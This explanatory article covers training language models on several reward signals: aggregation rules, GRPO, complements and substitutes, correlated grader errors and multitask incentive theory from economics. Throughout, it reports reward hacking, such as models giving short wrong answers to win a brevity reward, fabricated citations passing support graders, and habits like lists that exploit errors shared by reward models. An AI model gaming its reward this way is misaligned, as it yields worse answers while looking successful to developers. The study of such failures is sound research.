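# Complements and substitutes among reward signals in training AI systems on several objectives

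## Training a model on several scores at once

Developers usually want several things from a language model. They want correct answers, and they may also want those answers to be short, in the user's language, supported by sound citations and free of dangerous advice. Late in training, they therefore score the model's responses on several criteria, combine the scores into one number with a formula, and adjust the model to raise that number.

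Two scores are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements when each becomes more valuable, or easier to raise, as the other rises. Training raises only the combined score, so if brevity can make up for correctness, a model can earn more reward by giving shorter and worse answers.

### How graded responses change a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and through these to each possible response to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model samples responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses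 more likely. The loop then repeats with the changed model. Nobody has to write an ideal response, because the method only requires a way to tell better responses from worse ones once the model has produced them.

Many developers penalise a model for drifting from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. In Clay and colleagues' version, training maximises the expected reward, scaled by a constant, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The penalty helps keep the model's language fluent and discourages odd text that happens to score well. Its strength varies widely. In the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek writes that a weak penalty, or none at all, can work better for mathematics.

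The algorithm can only reinforce what the model actually produces. Clay and colleagues showed this by training models to reproduce one film quotation, rewarding only the complete string. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can solve this problem by giving the algorithm something to reinforce before the first full success. This matters when training on several scores, because the model's early attempts will earn some of them much more easily than others.

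### Kinds of grader

A grader is anything that scores a response, and the score is a reward signal. When a task has a checkable answer, a short program can grade responses. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the two rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model. The accuracy reward checks whether a solution is correct or code passes its unit tests, and the format reward checks whether a response has the required structure, such as special markers around the reasoning.

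No such program exists for a condolence letter or a piece of medical advice. The traditional approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge many responses and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments as a single number. This takes a lot of human labour. In a newer approach, another language model judges responses against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the prompt.

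Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write out how a rubric produces a score. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the judge returns a verdict $v_j$ of 1 if the criterion applies to the response and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to seek care, 3 for naming other warning signs, and −4 for stating a diagnosis as certain. A response that tells the user to seek care, names no other warning signs, and states a diagnosis as certain gets $(5-4)/8 = 0.125$. A response that earns both positive scores and avoids the penalty gets 1. Other developers let the judge give partial marks. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on agents that search the web and write long answers, the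 judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1.

Rubrics are replacing learned reward models in at least some large systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for its 2026 models, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models on hard-to-check tasks and had the model being trained judge its own outputs using rubrics.

It is hard to predict how a judge's mistakes will affect training. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges, then compared the results using three stronger reference models. On the medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained on its verdicts scored 0.37, while the one trained on Grok 4.20's scored 0.46. Agreement still mattered to some extent, since training with a very weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting score.

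### From a reward profile to one number

A correct answer can still run to ten pages or switch languages halfway through, so even a perfect check of correctness does not cover everything worth rewarding. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines a rule-based check of the outcome with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, adds rewards for format, citation quality and tool use to the rubric score. It gives the rubric the largest weight because the rubric carries most of the information about content. When rewards are combined like this, it helps to call the signal for the main aim primary and the rest auxiliary.

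The list of all the scores that one response receives is its reward profile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use a profile with three entries for mathematics,

$$\mathbf{r} = (r_{\text{accuracy}},\ r_{\text{format}},\ r_{\text{length}}),$$

so that a correct, well-formatted response that runs too long has the profile $(1, 1, 0)$. The usual training algorithms need a single number for each response, however, and so developers have to pick an aggregation rule. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write it as a function $f$ that takes the whole profile and returns one number:

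$$R_f = f(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K).$$

The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K$. With all weights equal to 1, a response with scores $(1, 1, 0)$ gets a total of 2. The update then depends only on that total, not on which two scores the response earned.

Developers can avoid some of this merging by training separate models first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covered reasoning, agent tasks and general alignment. For the V4 models, DeepSeek replaced that stage by training specialists for different domains, each with its own reward, and then training one student model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. But the specialists for different levels of reasoning effort still trained under different length penalties, so DeepSeek still had to decide how to weigh length against success.

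### GRPO and the advantage

Once each response has one number, the algorithm needs a standard to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with this second model. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the standard. For response $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

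$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per question, but this example uses four. One problem that Li and colleagues use asks for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, and the answer is 4. Suppose the model attempts this problem four times and is correct once, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation over these four responses is 0.433.

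| Response | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 16 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of response A gets the same advantage of +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a digression. The advantage also depends on how the other responses scored. If three of the four had been right, each correct response would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing about correctness from the prompt.

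The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on questions where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. A single correct response among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each correct response in a group that is half right gets 1. Some developers leave the division out. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for example, only subtracts the mean, which would give response A +0.75 and the others −0.25. With several signals, $r_i$ is usually the output of the aggregation rule, so the advantage compares responses by their merged scores.

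### The true objective and reward hacking

What the designers actually want is the true objective. The number that training raises is a proxy for it, and reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this exact. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, here the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

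$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. If the proxy instead rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two plans in the opposite order from the owner, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

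Optimizing a proxy reward is harmless far less often once a policy may act at random, as a language model does when it samples. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Suppose three responses have true values 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores 0, 2 and 3, so that both measures put them in the same order. A policy that tosses a coin between the worst and best responses averages 1.5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle response has a higher proxy score, 2, but a lower true value, 1. A proxy can therefore rank all the individual responses correctly and still be hackable, because it gets the differences in their values wrong.

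By this standard, almost every reward in use is hackable. This means that optimisation *could* go wrong, but Skalse and colleagues stress that training will not necessarily find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which a policy is hacking if its true reward falls below a threshold set by a base policy. In a traffic example, a controller trained on average speed is hacking if commuters end up worse off than under typical human driving.

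Such reversals occur in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models before and after training on rubrics. When the rubric omitted important faults, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The judges without a rubric are only a proxy for the true objective, but a better grader using the same rubric would not have removed the disagreement.

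### Two running examples

The first example is a mathematics model scored on correctness and brevity. The remainder problem comes from this experiment, in which Li and colleagues gave a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, the model produced a sound derivation of 205 tokens, slightly too long for the second reward, so its profile was $(1, 0)$. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, it gave a wrong answer of 8 tokens with no derivation, for a profile of $(0, 1)$. The same model can also solve this problem both briefly and correctly, for a profile of $(1, 1)$. Correctness is clearly the primary signal here, and most people would agree that the true objective is a correct answer that is no longer than necessary.

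Agreement is harder to reach on the second example, an assistant scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a flat refusal scores well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. An answer that adds instructions for producing a toxic gas may score well on helpfulness and fail on harmlessness. An answer that names the combinations to avoid and explains what to do after an accident can score well on both. Neither signal is obviously auxiliary, and developers may disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for a little more safety.

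In both examples, more than one kind of response earns reward, and some kinds are much easier to produce than others. Which kind will a model learn to produce?

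## What it means for two reward signals to be complements or substitutes

Researchers use the words complement and substitute for three different relations between reward signals. The first depends on the aggregation rule, which sets how much of one score makes up for a loss of another. The second depends on how easily the model can earn both scores with the same response. The third depends on the graders, because a response that fools all of them earns full reward without deserving it. The same two signals can be complements in one relation and substitutes in another.

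### In the aggregation rule

Let $R(a,b)$ be the combined score of a response with correctness $a$ and brevity $b$, each between 0 and 1. The cross-partial derivative,

$$\frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial a\,\partial b},$$

measures how the value of a small gain in correctness changes as brevity rises. If it is positive, the scores are complements, because a gain in correctness adds more reward to a brief response than to a long one. If it is negative, they are substitutes. In a weighted sum it is zero, so a gain in correctness is always worth the same.

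The geometric mean, $R=\sqrt{ab}$, has a positive cross-partial derivative. Raising correctness from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.02 to the reward when brevity is 0.1, and about 0.06 when brevity is 0.9. Under the plain average, the same increase adds 0.05 in both cases.

Many graders return only 0 or 1, so the reward can't be differentiated with respect to their scores. The same test then compares how much correctness adds to the reward for a brief response, $R(1,1)-R(0,1)$, with how much it adds for a long one, $R(1,0)-R(0,0)$. If the reward is 1 only when both graders pass the response, these differences are 1 and 0, and the scores are complements. If the reward is 1 when at least one grader passes it, the differences are 0 and 1, and the scores are substitutes.

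The marginal rate of substitution measures how much of one score buys back a unit of the other:

$$\text{MRS}=\frac{\partial R/\partial a}{\partial R/\partial b}.$$

The marginal rate of substitution between correctness and brevity is the gain in brevity that makes up for a small loss in correctness, per unit lost. If the reward is a weighted sum, this rate is always $w_a/w_b$, where $w_a$ is the weight on correctness and $w_b$ is the weight on brevity. With weights of 2 and 1, a model that loses 0.1 in correctness can recover the lost reward by gaining 0.2 in brevity, however wrong the answer already is. Economists call goods that trade at a fixed rate perfect substitutes. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, since no number of extra left shoes makes up for a missing right one.

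The two tests give different results for a weighted sum. Its cross-partial derivative is zero, which suggests that the scores are unrelated, but its constant marginal rate of substitution shows that they are perfect substitutes. For gaming, the rate of substitution matters more, because it measures how much a model must raise an easy score to make up for neglecting a hard one.

The cross-partial derivative also changes when developers rescale the reward. The logarithm of the geometric mean, $\tfrac12\log a+\tfrac12\log b$, has a cross-partial derivative of zero, although it ranks all responses in the same order as the geometric mean and has the same rate of substitution, $b/a$. Rescaling can still affect training, because two rewards that rank single responses identically can rank policies differently, as Skalse and colleagues showed. Under the geometric mean, a steady model that always scores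 $(0.5, 0.5)$ and an erratic one that scores $(0.9, 0.9)$ half the time and $(0.1, 0.1)$ otherwise both average 0.5. Under the product $ab$, the steady model averages 0.25 and the erratic one 0.41.

### From the average to the minimum

One formula covers a whole range of rules, from the average to the minimum:

$$R=\left(\tfrac12 a^p+\tfrac12 b^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Economists call this formula the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function and use it to describe, for example, how firms combine labour and capital. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. The number $p$ sets how easily one score replaces the other. The formula is the average at $p=1$, becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and becomes the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity.

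The marginal rate of substitution is $(b/a)^{1-p}$, so for any $p$ below 1 it changes with the ratio of the scores. The elasticity, $1/(1-p)$, is the percentage change in $b/a$ that goes with a 1% change in that rate. It is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum.

Suppose one response is correct but long-winded, with the profile $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another is middling, with the profile $(0.5, 0.5)$. The last column shows how much extra correctness is needed to make up for each unit of lost brevity, for small changes around the long-winded response.

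| Rule | $p$ | Score of (0.9, 0.1) | Score of (0.5, 0.5) | Correctness per unit of lost brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halfway to the geometric mean | ½ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | near 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 81 |
| Minimum | towards −∞ | 0.1 | 0.5 | no amount is enough |

The average rewards a model equally for either response. Every other rule in the table favours the middling one, more strongly as $p$ falls. Values of $p$ above 1 favour lopsided responses instead. For example, the long-winded response scores 0.64 at $p=2$.

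When graders only pass or fail a response, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum are the same rule, because every rule with $p$ at or below 0 gives 0 to a response that fails either grader. A drawback of training on these rules is that a model that fails both graders gets no extra reward for learning to pass just one.

The true objective has rates of exchange too. A patient might accept a longer answer for slightly better advice, but no amount of brevity would make up for a wrong dose. A rule can mislead training wherever its rates differ from the designers'. The rates may match for the responses a model gives now but differ later, once training has made the responses much shorter.

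### In production

Two qualities are complements in production if getting better at one makes the other easier to achieve, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. The idea comes from economic theory about workers with several tasks. As Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) summarise it in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, tasks are substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost.

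A language model does not tire as a worker does, but it still cannot produce every combination of qualities. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan represent this directly, as constraints on a model's output. Some models, they suggest, may be unable to avoid hallucinations without getting worse in other respects. For instance, let $x_1$ be the number of references that a model lists and $x_2$ the number that it has invented. The constraint

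$$0.1\,x_1 - x_2 \le 0$$

means that at least one reference in ten is an invention, so the model cannot produce a long list without any. Their analysis concerns prompting, where the constraints stay fixed. Training can loosen them.

One way to test for this relation is to train a model on one signal and measure the other quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Helping or Herding?*, where they trained a summarising model to be factually consistent with its source. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong, so this model lost detail as it gained factual consistency. The experiment shows how training changed the model when the reward did not include detail, but it does not prove that the model could not write summaries that were both accurate and detailed.

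The relation between two rewards can also change with the length of the response. In the remainder problem, the model's 205-token derivation only had to lose a few words to pass the brevity test, and cutting repetition may not harm the mathematics. Shortening it to 8 tokens means removing the derivation itself, which can make correctness and brevity very hard to combine.

### In information

Two graders can also be complements or substitutes as sources of information about a response. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the value of a signal by the decision it serves. Let $V(A)$ be the payoff that a decision-maker expects from choosing as well as possible after seeing signal $A$. In the simplest version of their definition, $A$ and $B$ are substitutes if

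$$V(A,B)-V(A)\ \le\ V(B)-V(\varnothing),$$

so that $B$ is worth no more to someone who already knows $A$ than to someone who knows nothing. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because each reveals much the same thing. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number alone shows whether they are.

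*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case of complements and one of substitutes. In its example of complements, two experts each see one of two fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the tosses differ. Either toss alone leaves the best estimate at one half, but both together determine the answer. If both experts instead see the same toss and the question is how it landed, their signals are substitutes, and the second expert adds no information.

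Two graders can be complements in the strict sense that their scores identify good answers only when used together. Suppose a good answer sounds confident when the evidence is strong and cautious when it is weak. One grader gives 1 to a confident answer and 0 to a cautious one, and another gives 1 for strong evidence and 0 for weak evidence. If all four combinations are equally common, neither score alone helps separate good answers from bad ones, but the two together separate them perfectly. Adding the scores ranks the answers wrongly. A confident answer on strong evidence gets 2, but a cautious answer on weak evidence, which is also good, gets 0, while both kinds of bad answer get 1.

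The more familiar reason to add a second grader is to catch faulty responses that the first one misses. Suppose two graders each pass 10% of faulty responses, and developers reject any response that either grader objects to. Of 100 faulty responses, one grader alone lets 10 through. With both graders, about 1 gets through if their errors are independent, and 10 get through if they make the same errors. By Chen and Waggoner's definition the graders are substitutes either way, since one grader alone stops 90 faulty responses and the other stops at most 10 more. A developer choosing graders needs a looser test, which is the share of one grader's misses that the other catches. In this example, that share is 90% if their errors are independent and zero if they make the same errors.

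How much this benefits training depends on how developers combine the two verdicts. If the graders' errors are independent, about 18 of the 100 faulty responses pass exactly one grader. These responses earn half the reward if developers average the verdicts, but none if they reject any response that either grader fails.

### Shared errors among graders

Real graders fall between these extremes. If each misses a fault with probability $q$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both miss it with probability

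$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

For $q=0.1$ this runs from 1% at $\rho=0$ to 10% at $\rho=1$.

Researchers have recently measured such correlations among language models used as judges. They often express the result as an effective number of independent judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.391, so its nine judges are worth about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.206 for ten judges comparing pairs of responses, equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two graders that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 4.5% of them at the first correlation and 2.9% at the second.

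Using different models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models, so a developer who picks the best available judges may get ones that share their remaining mistakes.

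Voting does little to correct errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group has the knowledge and voting fails to recover it, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

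Researchers had encountered the same problem earlier in work on reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In place of people, they used a much larger "gold" reward model to generate the training preferences and to score the final results. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement.

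Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The mean offers limited protection because one grader that overrates a response still raises its reward, even if the others score it accurately. When they used graders trained on the noisy preferences to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, selecting by the mean eventually lowered gold scores, and the two more cautious rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the problem required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

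Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. They built some ensembles from reward models with separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, and others from reward models with shared pretraining. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but two with separate pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. This variety helped in summarising Reddit posts. According to a larger reward model, summaries picked by an ensemble with separate pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

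However, every member of the ensemble shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. After training against the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, the assistant answered with lists about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw summaries double in length. Coste and colleagues may have found so little trouble because their gold model was itself a reward model. If it overrated the same habits as the five smaller ones, those habits would have raised the gold score instead of being counted as errors.

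Optimisation makes shared errors worse than their frequency suggests, because it searches for responses that score well. Suppose a model produces 16 faulty responses to a prompt, and two graders each have a 10% chance of passing any given response, independently of how they grade the other responses. The chance that at least one response passes both graders is 15% if the graders' errors are independent of each other and 81% if they are identical. Training then makes that kind of response more common.

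### Graders that learn together

Developers can also train two kinds of grader jointly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* with a preference model and an attribute model. The preference model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and the attribute model learns to predict separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Good attribute scores are expensive to collect, so the attribute model tends to be the weaker of the two.

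Zhang and colleagues first trained the two separately and averaged their outputs. Reinforcement learning with this average steadily improved quality on unfamiliar prompts, as measured by a larger reward model. But the average was worse than the preference model alone at selecting the best of several responses, since adding a grader that makes different mistakes can still do harm if it makes enough of them.

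They then trained one shared network with a preference output and an attribute output. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the attribute output's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 in one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model. The preference output's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter model. The title uses "complementary" to mean that learning to give each kind of score made the other easier to learn. This is complementarity in production, and it applies here to training the graders.

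In the same experiments, the two outputs showed little sign of complementing each other in information once they shared a network. Policies trained on the preference output alone did about as well as policies trained on the average of both. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, including a positive correlation between the two kinds of label, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The preference output therefore already contains much of the information the attribute output would add. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, a response could still score badly on one attribute if it scored well on others.

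### Correlation between scores and conflict between aims

Developers can easily measure how two scores correlate across a batch of responses, but the correlation doesn't establish any of the three relations. It can't establish the relation in the rule, because developers choose that formula and it doesn't depend on the model's responses.

Two rewards can be positively correlated even when raising one makes the other harder to raise. For example, a model may give short, correct answers to easy questions and long, often wrong answers to hard ones. Brevity and correctness are then positively correlated, but forcing the model to answer the hard questions briefly could make it wrong more often. Comparing responses to the same question avoids much of this confusion.

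The correlation between scores also differs from the correlation between errors. Suppose half of all responses are faulty, and two graders each independently misjudge 10% of the good responses and 10% of the faulty ones. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64 because both are usually right. To find out whether the graders share errors, developers need to know which responses are faulty.

Two aims conflict when no possible response satisfies both. An assistant cannot both give a user instructions for making a toxic gas and withhold them, however capable it is. Substitution in production is different because it only means that a particular model has difficulty combining two qualities, which further training may change. Substitution in the rule does not require conflict either. The remainder problem has an answer that is both brief and correct, but adding the two rewards gives the same total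 for a brief wrong answer as for a long correct one.

### A hard case

Suppose the designers of a research assistant want claims that are both specific and supported by sources. A precise claim without support is nearly worthless to them, and so is a well-supported platitude, so the product of the two qualities is a fair measure of the true objective. The model finds the qualities hard to combine, because specific claims need more exact evidence. The designers nevertheless train on the average of the two scores. With the ability it has, the model can give three kinds of response:

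| Response | Specificity | Support | Reward (average) | True value (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise but unsupported | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Supported but vague | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Fairly specific, partly supported | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The two qualities are complements in the true objective, substitutes in production, and perfect substitutes in the reward rule. Moving from the balanced response to either extreme is reward hacking, because it raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 0.16 to 0.09.

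The outcome would be different if the model could combine the qualities more easily. If it could produce a response with scores of $(0.6, 0.6)$, the average score would be 0.6, higher than for either extreme, and training would favour the response the designers want despite using the mistaken rule.

The model can also mix the two extremes. If half of its responses are precise but unsupported and the other half are supported but vague, it averages 0.5 for specificity and 0.5 for support. On a chart of the two averages, this looks better than scoring 0.4 on both in every response, although each response is worth less.

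Replacing the average with the minimum would rank the three responses correctly, with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The best available response would still be worth only 0.16 until the model improved, because changing the formula would not make specific claims easier to support. The minimum also depends on accurate scores. If the support grader accepts invented citations, a response full of precise but made-up claims can score 0.9 on both qualities. A second support grader would help if it looked up the sources. If it also accepted any citation in the right format, the fabricated response would score 0.9 from all three graders, and no formula could use those scores to distinguish it from a properly sourced response with the same scores.

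## How rewarding one task takes effort from another: the theory from economics

When a worker has two tasks and an employer can measure only one, a bonus for the measured task can lead the worker to neglect the other. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal (the employer) wants something done, and the agent (the worker) who does it has their own costs and preferences. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that how strongly the principal should reward the measured task depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes or complements in the agent's cost of effort.

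### A teacher with two tasks

Their main example is a teacher whose pupils take a standardised test. The test measures basic skills but not higher-order thinking. Let $t_1$ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking. The school gets a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$, and the teacher bears a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The test result is

$$x = t_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The teacher's pay is linear, with a fixed salary plus a rate $\alpha_1$ for each point of $x$. Because the result is noisy, a higher rate makes the teacher's income less predictable, and the school has to compensate a teacher who dislikes risk. This costs $\tfrac12 r\alpha_1^2\sigma^2$, where $r$ measures the dislike of risk (it is not a reward here).

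Subscripts stand for derivatives. $B_1$ is the marginal benefit of effort on basic skills, and $C_{12}$ is the change in the marginal cost of one task as effort on the other rises. If $C_{12}>0$, the tasks are substitutes, perhaps because a teacher who has been drilling pupils finds it harder to lead a good discussion. If $C_{12}<0$, they are complements, perhaps because pupils who know their arithmetic are easier to teach problem-solving.

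Holmström and Milgrom assume that the teacher would put some effort into both tasks without any bonus. The teacher then works on basic skills until the marginal cost equals the bonus, $C_1=\alpha_1$, and on higher-order thinking until the marginal cost is zero, $C_2=0$. Now suppose the school raises the bonus enough to get one more unit of $t_1$. To keep $C_2$ at zero, the teacher changes $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, so the school gains $B_1-B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$ in all. Against this gain it has to set the teacher's extra effort, which costs $\alpha_1$, and the extra risk. The best rate makes the gain and the costs equal:

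$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the value of more basic-skills teaching, including its effect on the other task. The denominator grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. In the table, $B_1$, $B_2$, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1.

| Relation between the tasks | $C_{12}$ | Best rate with $r\sigma^2=0.5$ | Best rate with a noiseless test |
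|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.09 | 1.5 |

The school values a unit of basic skills at 1. When the tasks are substitutes, it should pay only half that, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because the bonus draws effort away from higher-order teaching. When the tasks are complements, it should pay more than 1, because the bonus also encourages higher-order teaching.

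The cost of getting the rate wrong can be large. Suppose the tasks are substitutes with $C_{12}=0.5$, the benefit is $t_1+t_2$, and the teacher's cost is

$$C=\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+\tfrac12t_1t_2-t_1-t_2,$$

where the last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys a certain amount of teaching. The joint surplus is the benefit minus the costs of effort and risk, again with $r\sigma^2=0.5$.

| Rate | Basic skills | Higher-order thinking | Joint surplus |
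|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.36 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.22 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.75 |

A school that pays a bonus equal to the full value of basic skills ends up worse off than one that pays no bonus. The best rate can be negative. If higher-order thinking were worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula would give a rate of −0.36, meaning the school would dock a teacher's pay for good test results. Teachers could easily avoid this penalty by letting results slip, and Holmström and Milgrom point out that in cases like this the best rate may be zero.

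The formula contains $C_{12}$ but not $B_{12}$, so whether the two kinds of teaching are complements for the school affects the rate only indirectly, by changing the value of a little more of each at the effort levels the teacher chooses.

### When the best incentive is none

The teacher's tasks compete only partly for effort. Holmström and Milgrom also consider a home renovation contractor whose tasks compete completely. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and gives helpful advice. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total time worked, and up to a certain number of hours the contractor is happy to work without a bonus. Work done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly it is finished.

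Under these assumptions, their Proposition 1 states that the best bonus for speed is zero. Without a bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and divides the hours as the homeowner asks. With any bonus, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the time on speed and the job is worthless. With a penalty for speed, the contractor works only on care and for fewer hours. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so measurement noise is not the cause.

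This sudden switch depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes for the contractor and on care being essential to the homeowner. If the homeowner valued only the sum of care and speed, a contractor who worked only on speed would do no harm. So although $B_{12}$ is missing from the teacher formula, the contractor's specialisation is so damaging because care and speed are complements for the homeowner.

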